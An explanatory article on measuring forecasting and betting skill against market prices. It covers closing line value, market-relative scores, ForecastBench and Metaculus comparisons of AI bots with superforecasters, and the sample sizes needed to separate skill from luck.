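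Bettors can be judged by closing line value, which measures how much better their odds were than the closing odds. The closing price has had the most time to absorb information, so it should be the best available forecast. Closing line value also varies much less than betting results. A $1 bet at odds of 2.10 with a 50% chance of winning earns an average of 5 cents, with a standard deviation of $1.05. A bettor would need about 1,760 such bets for the expected profit to be two standard errors above zero. If closing line value also averages 5% and has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 16 bets are enough.

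The bettor gets this speed by using the market's final estimate in place of each result, so any error in that estimate carries over into the bettor's score. In Simon's baseball data, the closing prices of weekend day games were worse estimates than earlier prices. *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (2012) found no significant difference in predictive value between opening and closing spreads. But the spread moved by 2 points or more in only about 10% of those games, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference. Miller and Rapach found that NFL spreads became more informative over the week.

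A single bookmaker's closing odds are a worse benchmark than the average across bookmakers. Kaunitz and colleagues found that the average closing odds closely matched how often teams won, even in matches where one bookmaker's odds were far enough from the average to be worth betting on.

The favourite-longshot bias also makes closing line value misleading for bets on outsiders. If an outsider closes at a margin-free 10.00 but wins only 8% of the time, a bet at 10.50 has a closing line value of 5% and an expected loss of 16%.

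In *The Truth about Closing Line Value*, Whelan tested the measure on 3,670 NBA games from three seasons. He compared sportsbooks' earlier odds with the median closing odds and sorted the possible bets into ten groups by closing line value. The top group earned 11.4%. The next group had an average closing line value of 5% but earned only 0.2%, and three of the five groups with positive values made no profit. Whelan concludes that the popular advice that beating the closing line guarantees long-run profit is largely wrong.

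However, he compared the odds with closing odds that still included the margin, which cost the average bettor 4.5%. Beating those odds by 5% should therefore earn 1.05 × 0.955 − 1, or 0.3%, almost exactly what he found. His data support the closing price as a forecast, at least for this market, and show why bettors have to remove the margin before comparing prices.

Bettors can also move the closing line themselves. *The Wisdom of Crowds, Refined*, a page by the betting company Sharpery, describes a bookmaker cutting an NFL spread from 6.5 to 5.5 points as skilled bettors back the underdog. The bettors who took 6.5 then have a better price than the close, whether or not they were right. Suppose a trader who knows nothing buys Yes from an LMSR market maker and moves the price from 50 to 60 cents, paying about 55 cents per contract. If the price stays there until the close, the trader's closing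 line value is 9%. Rasooly and Rozzi's random trades on Manifold would have earned a positive closing line value, because the prices they moved had only partly recovered after two months.

### The market-relative score

A forecaster who only states a probability has no odds to compare with the closing odds, but an organiser can compare the forecaster's score with the market's. The market-relative score is the market price's score minus the forecaster's score on the same questions, so it is positive when the forecaster did better. If the price is 70%, the forecaster says 80% and the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.09 and the forecaster's is 0.04, so the market-relative score is +0.05. If the event doesn't happen, it is 0.49 − 0.64, or −0.15.

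For a true probability *q*, a price *P* and a forecast *r*, the expected market-relative score is

(*P* − *q*)² − (*r* − *q*)².

If the market price of 70% is right, a forecaster who says 80% has an expected score of −0.01. A forecaster who copies the price scores exactly zero whatever the outcome, because their Brier score equals the market's.

A raw Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate *b* has an expected score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 on coin tosses and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. A score of 0.10 is therefore very good on the first set of questions and very bad on the second. The market price usually also scores well on easy questions, so subtracting its score from the forecaster's removes much of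 this difference.

If everyone answers the same questions, the market-relative score ranks entrants in the same order as the Brier score. Vaticinus Research (2026) proved this in one line in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* and confirmed it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Subtracting the price's average score shifts every result by the same amount, so it changes where zero falls on the ranking but not the order. The order can change only when entrants answer different questions.

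A forecaster with a negative market-relative score can still add information to the price. Alur and colleagues built a system that was less accurate than the price but received a third of the weight in the best mixture of the two. To find out whether a forecaster adds information, an organiser has to test the mixture directly.

Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, ran this test on 370,972 forecasts by language models from July 2024 to May 2026. Adding a model's forecast improved the average logarithmic score by only about 0.001, and newer models did no better than older ones. The improvement was about 0.09 for human superforecasters, in the one round that included them. The size of the human advantage is uncertain because only 23 people answered enough questions to count, and they covered only 56 distinct market questions.

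Most of those model forecasts came from simple prompts, not from systems like Alur's. Vaticinus Research found that systems with research tools added somewhat more, but describes the result as fragile. The test also works better for groups than for individuals. When Vaticinus Research randomly split the questions in half, ranking forecasters by the weight each deserved when combined with the market price had a reliability of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for ranking them by Brier score.

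### Three prices to compare with

"The market price" can mean the price the forecaster saw, the price at submission, or a later price. Suppose a bot's prompt contains a price of 40%, the live price is 55% when the bot submits and 70% a week later, and the event then happens. The table gives the market-relative Brier scores of a bot that answers 50% and a bot that copies the live price.

| Baseline | Price | Bot that answers 50% | Bot that copies the live price |
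|---|---|---|---|
| Price in the prompt | 40% | +0.110 | +0.158 |
| Price at submission | 55% | −0.048 | 0 |
| Price a week later | 70% | −0.160 | −0.113 |

The price in the prompt is the right baseline for measuring what a bot added to the information it was given, but it also credits a bot with skill for running a web search. Using the price at submission removes that credit and comes closest to measuring whether the bot could have traded profitably. A later price includes news that no entrant had, so losing to it doesn't indicate poor forecasting.

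A later price is more useful as a substitute for the result, as in closing line value. ForecastBench (2025) originally scored open market questions against the crowd's current forecast, then switched to the real outcome once they resolved. This gives early scores on questions that take years to resolve. But prices often barely move, so a bot that copies the market price looks almost perfect until the question resolves. If the price goes from 50% to 52%, the bot's provisional squared error is 0.0004.

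### What ForecastBench measures

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions" that software generates from sources such as stock prices and conflict records. The other half are "market questions", such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The overall score gives the two halves equal weight.

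Entrants on the main "tournament" leaderboard may use any tools, and their prompts include the market price. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger), the institute's own account of its method, explains that this price is typically ten days old by the time forecasts are due. It also says that the benchmark adjusts each score for the question's difficulty, which for a market question is the market's own Brier score. The leaderboard therefore already ranks entrants on market questions by their score relative to the market.

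Their post doesn't give the date of the price that sets the difficulty. *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis from August 2026, found in the benchmark's public code that it is the price on the day the forecasts are due. It reports that the institute confirmed this and reasoned that entrants with tools can look up the current price. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the due-date price had a Brier score of 0.0767, and the older price given in the prompt had a score of 0.0843. An entrant who copies the price in the prompt therefore finishes slightly below zero.

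The zero point isn't visible on the leaderboard because the leaderboard publishes results on another scale, the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026) define the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. They first described it as strictly proper but later withdrew the claim. On a single question, the index falls in proportion to the distance between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who believes 70% maximizes their expected score by answering 100%. Over hundreds of questions, the index uses the square root of the average Brier score, which one answer barely changes, so the incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears.

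*The Copier Line* calculated the baseline score a forecaster would get by copying the market price. As of 11 August 2026, copying the price in the prompt would have scored 70.9 on market questions, and copying the newer price would have scored 72.3. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 75.6, and the leading AI system, from Cassi AI, scored 76.6.

The analysis then tested each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions against the market. Some entries will beat the market by luck, so the analysis used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

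The first number is solid, though the entries go back to July 2024 and include many old models. The author writes that these entries lost to the price "they were handed", but the test used a newer price, which is harder to beat. On the published index, 239 of 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than the newer price, and 204 scored no better than the older price in their prompts. Most entries would therefore have done at least as well by copying the older price.

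The second number is much weaker evidence. With 527 entries, the correction counts a lone entry as a winner only if its *p*-value is below about 0.0001. The analysis resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times, so its smallest possible *p*-value was 0.0005. It could have found a winner only if at least six entries had reached that minimum, so it would have missed a lone system that really beat the market.

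Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Cassi's market-relative score was +0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' was +0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). Others had singled out both before the analysis, so there is a reasonable case for judging them without the correction, in which case both beat the market.

Other evidence suggests that much of ordinary entrants' performance comes from the price. ForecastBench runs its own simple models with and without the price in the prompt. Their typical index on market questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, then the best AI on market questions, had submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices.

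Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared forecasting systems with a baseline that used no language model. The baseline copied the market price on market questions and used historical frequencies on dataset questions. Across 400 past ForecastBench questions, it had an overall index of 69.9. Entries from Cassi, xAI and Lightning Rod Labs did not significantly beat it. Murphy's own agent significantly beat it by 3.4 points overall, but the agent's 2.3-point advantage on market questions alone was not significant. There were only 200 market questions, too few to detect a small advantage.

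### Have AI systems matched superforecasters?

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a *p*-value of 0.41, and the same test gave values between 0.14 and 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so. The institute cautioned that the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and that the confidence intervals overlap substantially.

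Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from one session in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although earlier research found that teams do better. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, also from Good Judgment, adds that about eight superforecasters answered each question, while the company normally uses at least 16, and that AI developers now know where the dataset questions come from.

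These objections are strong when applied to the best that superforecasters can do. A high *p*-value is also weak evidence that two forecasters are equally accurate. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, and on those their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market. Cassi answered different questions, so the comparison depends entirely on the adjustment for question difficulty. On market questions, it compares Cassi's lead of 0.022 over the market price with the superforecasters' lead of 0.017, and both leads have wide margins of error.

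Typical entrants do better relative to the market price when it is near 50%, so a given lead is easier to achieve on some sets of questions than on others. The adjustment doesn't account for this. *The Copier Line* estimated that correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would change their score by only about 0.0006, so the mix probably doesn't explain the result.

The published index has also created a misleading trend. In April, Good Judgment cited a lead of 80.3 to 75.8 for the superforecasters on market questions. By August their score had fallen to 75.6, though none of their forecasts had changed. It fell because the index adds back the market's average Brier score over all resolved questions, which had risen by 37% as harder questions resolved. The superforecasters' lead over the market stayed the same. The market-relative score is therefore better for tracking progress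 over time.

Good Judgment also complains that nobody has checked whether the top systems just collect market prices. Copying the price on ForecastBench's own question can't explain Cassi's positive score, because copying scores zero at best. But a system could beat a play-money price on Manifold by copying a more active real-money market on the same event. An organiser could test for this by also scoring entrants against the best price available on any platform.

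The company's own evidence for superforecasters is thin. It cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on American interest-rate decisions, and reports that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on those decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance and the market was in the low 90s. A 92% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, so forecasting 100% improved the score very little.

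A fairer test has people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. According to Wilson, the ten best bots in the Metaculus comparison trailed ten professionals by 20.0 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. Good Judgment replies in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that Metaculus professionals are not its superforecasters, who work in teams. The company has invited the AI labs to a direct contest, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

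de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, changed his mind over the same period. In 2025 he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and by August 2026 he thought they were close. He has worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen, so he has an interest in the answer, but the Metaculus results point the same way.

### When there is no good price

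Many questions have no market, or one with too few traders for the price to be informative. Peer scores avoid this problem by using the other entrants as the baseline, but that baseline changes with the field. If a forecaster answers 70% and the event happens, the peer score is +15.4 when everyone else said 60% and −13.4 when everyone else said 80%. A bot can therefore improve its peer score by entering a weaker tournament. If every bot runs on the same model and makes the same mistake, all their peer scores are zero and the leaderboard doesn't reveal the mistake.

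Copying a good market price can also earn a positive peer score. An organiser can find out how much by entering a bot that always submits the price, and any entrant that scores below the bot did worse than simply copying the price.

*The Copier Line* cites a simulation in which the institute compared scoring methods, knowing each forecaster's true skill. When forecasters answered different questions, rankings by difficulty-adjusted Brier score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores. These results favour a market baseline where good prices exist, though the institute was testing a method it had designed.

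Timing is another problem for peer scores, since late forecasters know more than early ones. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the median of the 11 most recent forecasts by other people. This baseline is fixed when the forecaster submits, and copying it scores zero. It would fail on questions with few forecasters, or if the previous 11 had all copied each other. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a Metaculus ranking of AI models that also uses a fixed reference model. It sets GPT-4o's skill to zero, so a model's score doesn't depend on who else enters that season.

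Markets, crowds and reference models can all be wrong, and a forecaster who shares their error will look better than it should. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoid this by asking about simulated worlds, including cities in an open-source version of the game SimCity. They pause a simulation, give the model a written report of its state, and then run the simulation forward from that point 1,000 times. If a disaster happens in 20 of the runs, its probability is about 2%, and a forecast of 10% has an excess Brier score of 0.08², or 0.0064. This method avoids both the wait for a real event and the luck in a single outcome.

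The SimCity test included 940 questions about rare events, with an average probability of 1.5%. All 24 models overestimated these probabilities, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, so a model with this bias would lose to the price on many of them. Lee and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning settings, which may have made the errors larger. The models' rankings on the simulated worlds correlated at 0.90 with their Metaculus rankings, but much of that correlation comes from general ability. After Lee and colleagues controlled for scores on other AI benchmarks, the remaining correlation was positive but not statistically significant.

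## Telling skill from luck

Luck alone can make a bettor profitable or give a forecaster a better score than the market price. The number of results needed to rule out luck depends on the size of the advantage and how much results vary. For the advantages bettors and forecasters usually have, it takes hundreds or thousands of results.

### From bets to questions

At decimal odds of 1.91, a bettor who wins 52.4% of the time breaks even. Suppose someone really wins 55%. The result of one bet, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the win rate over *n* bets has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. Researchers usually want a two-sided test that flags a break-even bettor only 5% of the time and detects a real advantage 80% of the time. For that, the advantage of 2.64 points has to equal about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

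*n* = (2.8 × 0.5/0.0264)² ≈ 2,800 bets.

That is more than ten NFL seasons of betting on every game. After 1,000 bets, the same bettor would pass the test only about 39% of the time.

The market-relative score allows a similar calculation. Let *b* be the price, *p* the forecast, *q* the true probability and *x* the outcome, 1 or 0. The market's Brier score minus the forecaster's is

(*b* − *x*)² − (*p* − *x*)² = 2(*p* − *b*)(*x* − *m*), where *m* = (*b* + *p*)/2.

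Only *x* is random, and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so the variance of the score on one question is

4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)².

If the price is 60% and the forecast is 80%, the score is +0.12 if the event happens and −0.28 if it doesn't. The gap between the two possible scores is always twice the gap between the forecast and the price, so forecasts further from the price have noisier scores.

The midpoint *m* works like a bettor's break-even rate. A forecaster who correctly says 55% when the price is 50% gains on average only because the event happens more than 52.5% of the time, which is close to the break-even rate at odds of 1.91. This forecaster would need about 3,100 questions to pass the same test.

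Larger advantages take fewer questions to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, used this variance to plan a benchmark in which AI agents forecast Polymarket questions. They assumed that the forecaster is always 15 points from the price and that events have about a 50% chance, and they used a one-sided test, which looks only for forecasters who beat the price. Detecting an average lead of 0.02 over the price then takes 348 questions, and detecting a lead of 0.01 takes 1,392. A two-sided test would need about 440 questions for the larger lead.

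The fourfold rise comes from holding the forecaster's distance from the price at 15 points. A forecaster who moves 15 points from the price and gains only 0.01 is moving too far, because a gain of that size means the true probability is typically 10.8 points from the price. Moving only 10.8 points would raise the lead to 0.0117 and cut the number of questions needed to about 530. When a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, the average lead equals the squared distance from the price. A smaller lead then means a smaller distance and less noise, so halving the lead only doubles the number of questions needed.

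| Lead over the price | Questions needed, always 15 points from the price | Questions needed, forecast exactly right | Distance from the price if exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 120 | 22 points |
| 0.02 | 348 | 310 | 14 points |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 620 | 10 points |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 1,240 | 7 points |

These numbers assume that the questions are independent. If 350 questions come in groups of seven, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.2, they provide only about as much evidence as 160 independent ones.

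Nechepurenko and Shuvalov have so far published a simulated leaderboard that uses the names of real models only as labels. They gave three of the simulated agents information that the price lacked. After 350 questions, those agents led the price by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of the leads was statistically significant. The largest was 0.0049, with a standard error of 0.0036.

### Randomising a trader's bets

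These formulas don't suit a trader whose bets vary widely in price and size. A researcher can instead keep each trade's market, time, price and size, and toss a coin to decide whether the trader bought or sold. Reversing a trade at the same price turns a profit into an equal loss. The researcher recalculates the total profit, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the random trades earn at least as much as the real ones.

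Suppose one trader made $10,000 on a single contract and lost $100 on each of 20 others, for a profit of $8,000. If the direction of each trade were chosen at random, the profit would be at least that large half the time, because reaching $8,000 depends only on the direction of the one large trade. Another trader won $50 on each of 60 trades and lost $50 on each of 40, for a profit of $1,000. Random directions would do at least that well only 2.8% of the time, so the smaller profit is much better evidence of skill.

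A test that simulates luck with coin tosses must use a single toss for each group of related trades. Someone who buys a 50-cent contract in ten instalments and wins has made one decision, which had a 50% chance of being right by luck. A separate toss for each instalment would put the chance of winning all ten at 1 in 1,024.

Passing the test doesn't show where the advantage comes from. A trader who reads news faster than others would pass, but a trader who only buys favourites underpriced because of the favourite-longshot bias would also pass, given enough trades. A version of the test can compare two forecasters who answered the same questions. For each question, the researcher decides at random whether to swap their answers, then repeats this many times and counts how often the gap between their average scores is at least as large as the real one.

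### Skilled accounts on Polymarket

*Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (Roberto Gomez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Jensen and Howard Kung, 2026) applied the randomisation test to Polymarket. According to Digital Today, the study covered 1.72 million accounts that traded $13.76 billion in 210,322 markets from 2023 to 2025, and classified 3.14% of the accounts as skilled winners. LeCompte (2026), in *Wisdom of a Few?*, reports that these accounts and the market makers, who were another 0.1% of accounts, took more than 30% of the profits.

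TodayOnChain reports that only 12% of the top earners qualified as skilled under this test, as one would expect if many large profits came from a few large positions.

The 3.14% is weak evidence by itself, because a few percent of accounts would pass a test at the usual 5% level by luck. The results in a separate sample are stronger evidence. Of the accounts classed as skilled, 44% were classed as skilled again, a higher rate than among active mutual funds. If the whole group had passed by luck, only a few percent would have passed again. Assuming lucky accounts pass again 3% of the time, 42% of the group had real skill if skilled accounts always pass again, and 53% did if they pass again 80% of the time.

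The test also misses skilled people who trade little. The study used accounts with at least 10 trades. A trader who makes ten equal bets at 50 cents has to win nine to pass a one-sided 5% test, and one who truly wins 55% of such bets does that only 2% of the time.

In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram argues that an informed minority, not the crowd, makes prediction markets accurate. That minority's profits fit this view but don't prove it, since a trader can profit from a price without moving it much. The study also flagged 1,950 accounts for possible insider trading, but found their activity too event-specific to explain the market's overall accuracy.

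Akey and colleagues are more cautious about skill. They found modest persistence in monthly performance across 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion, but they warn that sample selection may explain it.

Selection can make performance look persistent even among traders with no skill. Suppose 100 cautious traders gain or lose 1% at random each month, 100 bold traders gain or lose 50%, and any account that loses 50% in a month closes and drops out of the data. After two months, about 25 bold accounts remain, all of which gained 50% in both months, so the best surviving accounts in the first month are also the best in the second.

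Both papers can be right, because profit in a single month depends heavily on a few large positions and would predict the next month's profit poorly even if a small skilled group existed. An operator choosing which traders or bots to follow has reason to select them with the randomisation test and then check them on later trades, including those of accounts that have since closed.

### Correcting for many entrants

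If none of 274 bots had any advantage over the market price, about 14 would still pass a one-sided 5% test. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of bots, so each bot needs a *p*-value below 0.00018. Detecting a lead of 0.02 then takes about 1,100 questions instead of 348.

The Bonferroni correction guards against even one false winner. A less strict correction, like the one *The Copier Line* applied to ForecastBench, compares the *k*th smallest *p*-value with *k* times the Bonferroni threshold. If ten of the 274 bots pass, the tenth needs a *p*-value of only 0.0018 or lower.

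Both corrections require knowing how many people tried. The system that reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi multiplied its money about 57,000 times. A gambler who starts with $35, bets everything at fair prices each time and stops at $2 million has about a 1 in 57,000 chance of getting there. If the holder of each of Polymarket's 1.72 million accounts tried this, about 30 would succeed. The system's full list of trades would be much better evidence than its final balance, because a researcher could run the randomisation test on it.

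### Metaculus' bots and professionals

Metaculus has compared a team of its best bots with a team of professionals in six seasons. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
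| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to +2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to +6 |

The intervals up to mid-2025 come from Metaculus, and the summer 2026 interval follows from the *p*-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.

The bots improved by 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, which is about four standard errors and too large for luck to explain. The change from spring to summer 2026 is well within the range of luck (*p* = 0.784).

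The 2026 results don't show that the teams are equal either. The teams shared 99 questions in spring, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 5 points. If the true gap were 1.25 points, Metaculus would need about 1,650 questions to detect it, or nearly 17 seasons of that size.

A bold forecaster can win most questions and still score worse on average. If events happen 85% of the time, someone who always says 95% beats someone who says 85% whenever the event happens, but loses by much more when it doesn't. In spring the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, and coin tosses would give a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. But Metaculus reports that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which left the two teams close on average.

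The contest also tests whether bots that do well on one set of questions do well on another. Metaculus chooses its team of ten using only the questions that the professionals don't answer, then scores the team on the questions they do answer. In summer 2026 the chosen ten scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the best bots on the first set were still good on the second.

The order of the bots within the top ten is much less certain. GreeneiBot2 won the spring season with an average peer score of 18.9 (95% interval 15.2 to 22.6), and the tenth-place bot averaged 13.9 (9.2 to 18.6). Even the tenth bot's average is almost six standard errors above zero, so its advantage over the average entrant would remain statistically significant after any correction for testing 173 entrants.

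Shorter contests give weaker evidence about individual entrants' skill. Alexander puts the Metaculus Cup at about fifty questions a season. With that few questions, GreeneiBot2's interval would widen from about 4 points either side to about 9, more than the gap between first and tenth place in the spring bot season. On 20 August 2026, de Neufville found bots in first place and in five of the top ten places of the summer Cup, and AFP later reported that AI systems had finished first and second. These results are good evidence that bots now compete with the strongest human entrants, but they only weakly indicate which bot is best.

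### Several tests on one World Cup

Several research teams used the 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup to test AI forecasts made before kickoff. *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 systems. The best, Claude Opus 4.7 with web search, picked the right result (home win, draw or away win) 70.7% of the time. The most popular pick in a group of football fans was right 69.7% of the time, the bookmaker BetVictor's favoured result 68.3%, and Polymarket's favoured result 65.4%.

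Over 104 matches, the best system's lead over BetVictor is two or three matches. The two markets differ by three matches, so the choice of benchmark matters more than that lead. Wang, Gui and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, because the odds and the forecasts date from different times and don't all cover the same matches.

Comparing the forecasts match by match removes some of the luck, since both sides are right or wrong together in most matches. Suppose that the system was right and the bookmaker wrong in five matches, and the reverse happened in three. If the two were equally skilled, the system would come out ahead in at least five of those eight matches 36% of the time. If the system's true lead were 2.4 percentage points and only one side was right in 8% of matches, detecting the lead would take about 1,100 matches, or more than ten World Cups. Wang, Gui and colleagues also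 used the same matches to pick the best of the 13 systems, which favours whichever system was luckiest.

*WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian et al., 2026) is a separate benchmark with an almost identical name. Its best model, Claude Opus 4.8, picked 66.3% of results correctly, two matches more than backing the bookmaker's favourite every time. Wang, Bian and colleagues also scored six models on seven predictions per match, including the half-time result and the exact score. To measure the luck in the ranking, they built 10,000 artificial tournaments, each with 104 matches drawn at random, with repeats. Claude came first in 53.6% of them.

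They then added up the same predictions in five ways and got three different winners. Two of the five rankings covered the first and second halves of the tournament, so comparing them tests whether performance persisted. Claude was first and then second, but Seed, a ByteDance model, rose from fifth to first, and GPT fell from second to fifth. The rank correlation between the halves was −0.14. With only six models, that is compatible with modest differences in skill, but the first half would have been a poor guide to the second. Accuracy by round is even less reliable. For example, the models' 8.3% average in the semi-finals comes from only two matches.

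Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, gave four AI assistants a virtual $100 to stake on each match. All four agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the market. Their betting returns differed far more, from −18.1% for Claude to +10.3% for Grok.

Ding and colleagues take the returns as a sign that the models differ as decision-makers. The models did bet differently, as Claude bet against the market's favourite 58% of the time and Grok only 5%. It is harder to tell from one tournament whether one style is better. Favourites won more often than their prices implied, and betting $100 on every favourite would have earned about 10%, almost the same as Grok. If the stakes had been equal, the standard error would have been about 7 percentage points for Grok's return and 14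 for Claude's, so the gap between them is less than two standard errors.

Results for individual models also differ between studies. In Schröder and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search matched the bookmakers' closing odds. In Ding and colleagues' test, it had the worst Brier score of the four assistants. Without search, it was right in only 59.8% of matches in *WorldCupArena*, the second-lowest accuracy of the 13 systems. The prompts, timing and search tools differed, so a small lead in one test may not hold in another. Where the studies' findings agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be across separate tournaments, because the studies use the same 104 results.

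### When the forecaster is a model

A record of 2,800 bets is useful only if the bettor's skill stays about the same throughout. AI systems change too quickly for that. A bot that Metaculus built on OpenAI's o1 won in the first quarter of 2025, and one it built on o3 came second in the next quarter. In spring 2026 none of Metaculus's own bots reached the top ten, and the best of them used GPT-5.1. Developers also change a bot's models and research tools without changing its name, so results from several seasons under one name may come from several different forecasters.

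A model can answer far more questions than a person in the same time. A season of 300 to 500 questions is roughly enough to detect a lead of 0.02 over the price before the model is out of date, though not a lead of 0.005. Running old and new versions on the same questions also makes comparisons more precise, because question difficulty and luck in the outcomes affect both versions. Schröder and colleagues built their benchmark this way, and Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots on the same questions in spring 2026. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 and GPT-5.1 scored 11.3, but their intervals overlap widely, so the apparent decline may be luck.

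Past questions provide larger samples, but the answers may be in a model's training data or turn up in its searches. Suppose the market's average Brier score is 0.20 and a model has access to the answers to 5% of the questions. Even if it only matches the market price on the rest, its average score will be 0.01 better than the market's. Adding more past questions shrinks the standard error but leaves this false lead at 0.01, so the lead eventually looks statistically significant.

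Asking about events that haven't happened yet avoids this, as long as the organiser controls the timing. In *WorldCup Arena*, the background files contained only the results of matches already played, every model answered before kickoff so that it couldn't look up the score, and the researchers fixed and archived each prompt before calling any model. The sample is small, however, because a World Cup has only 104 matches. An organiser can use questions about past events to choose between designs and keep questions about future events for the final test.

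A model can also answer the same question repeatedly without remembering its earlier answers, which a bettor can't do. If its probability typically varies by 10 percentage points between runs, the variation adds 0.01 to its expected Brier score, and averaging ten runs cuts that to 0.001. Repeated runs don't reduce the luck in the outcomes. That requires new questions or simulated worlds that a researcher can run many times.

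Developers can test many versions of a bot with little effort, which also makes it easy to pick one that was just lucky. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 with different search tools, and the differences between their scores were small enough to be noise. If luck typically moves each of eleven equally good bots by 1.5 points, independently of the others, the best will appear about 2.4 points better than their average. A developer who tries eleven versions and publishes the best one's score will therefore overstate its skill. Publishing the number of versions tried would let readers correct for this, and testing the chosen version on new questions would remove the overstatement.
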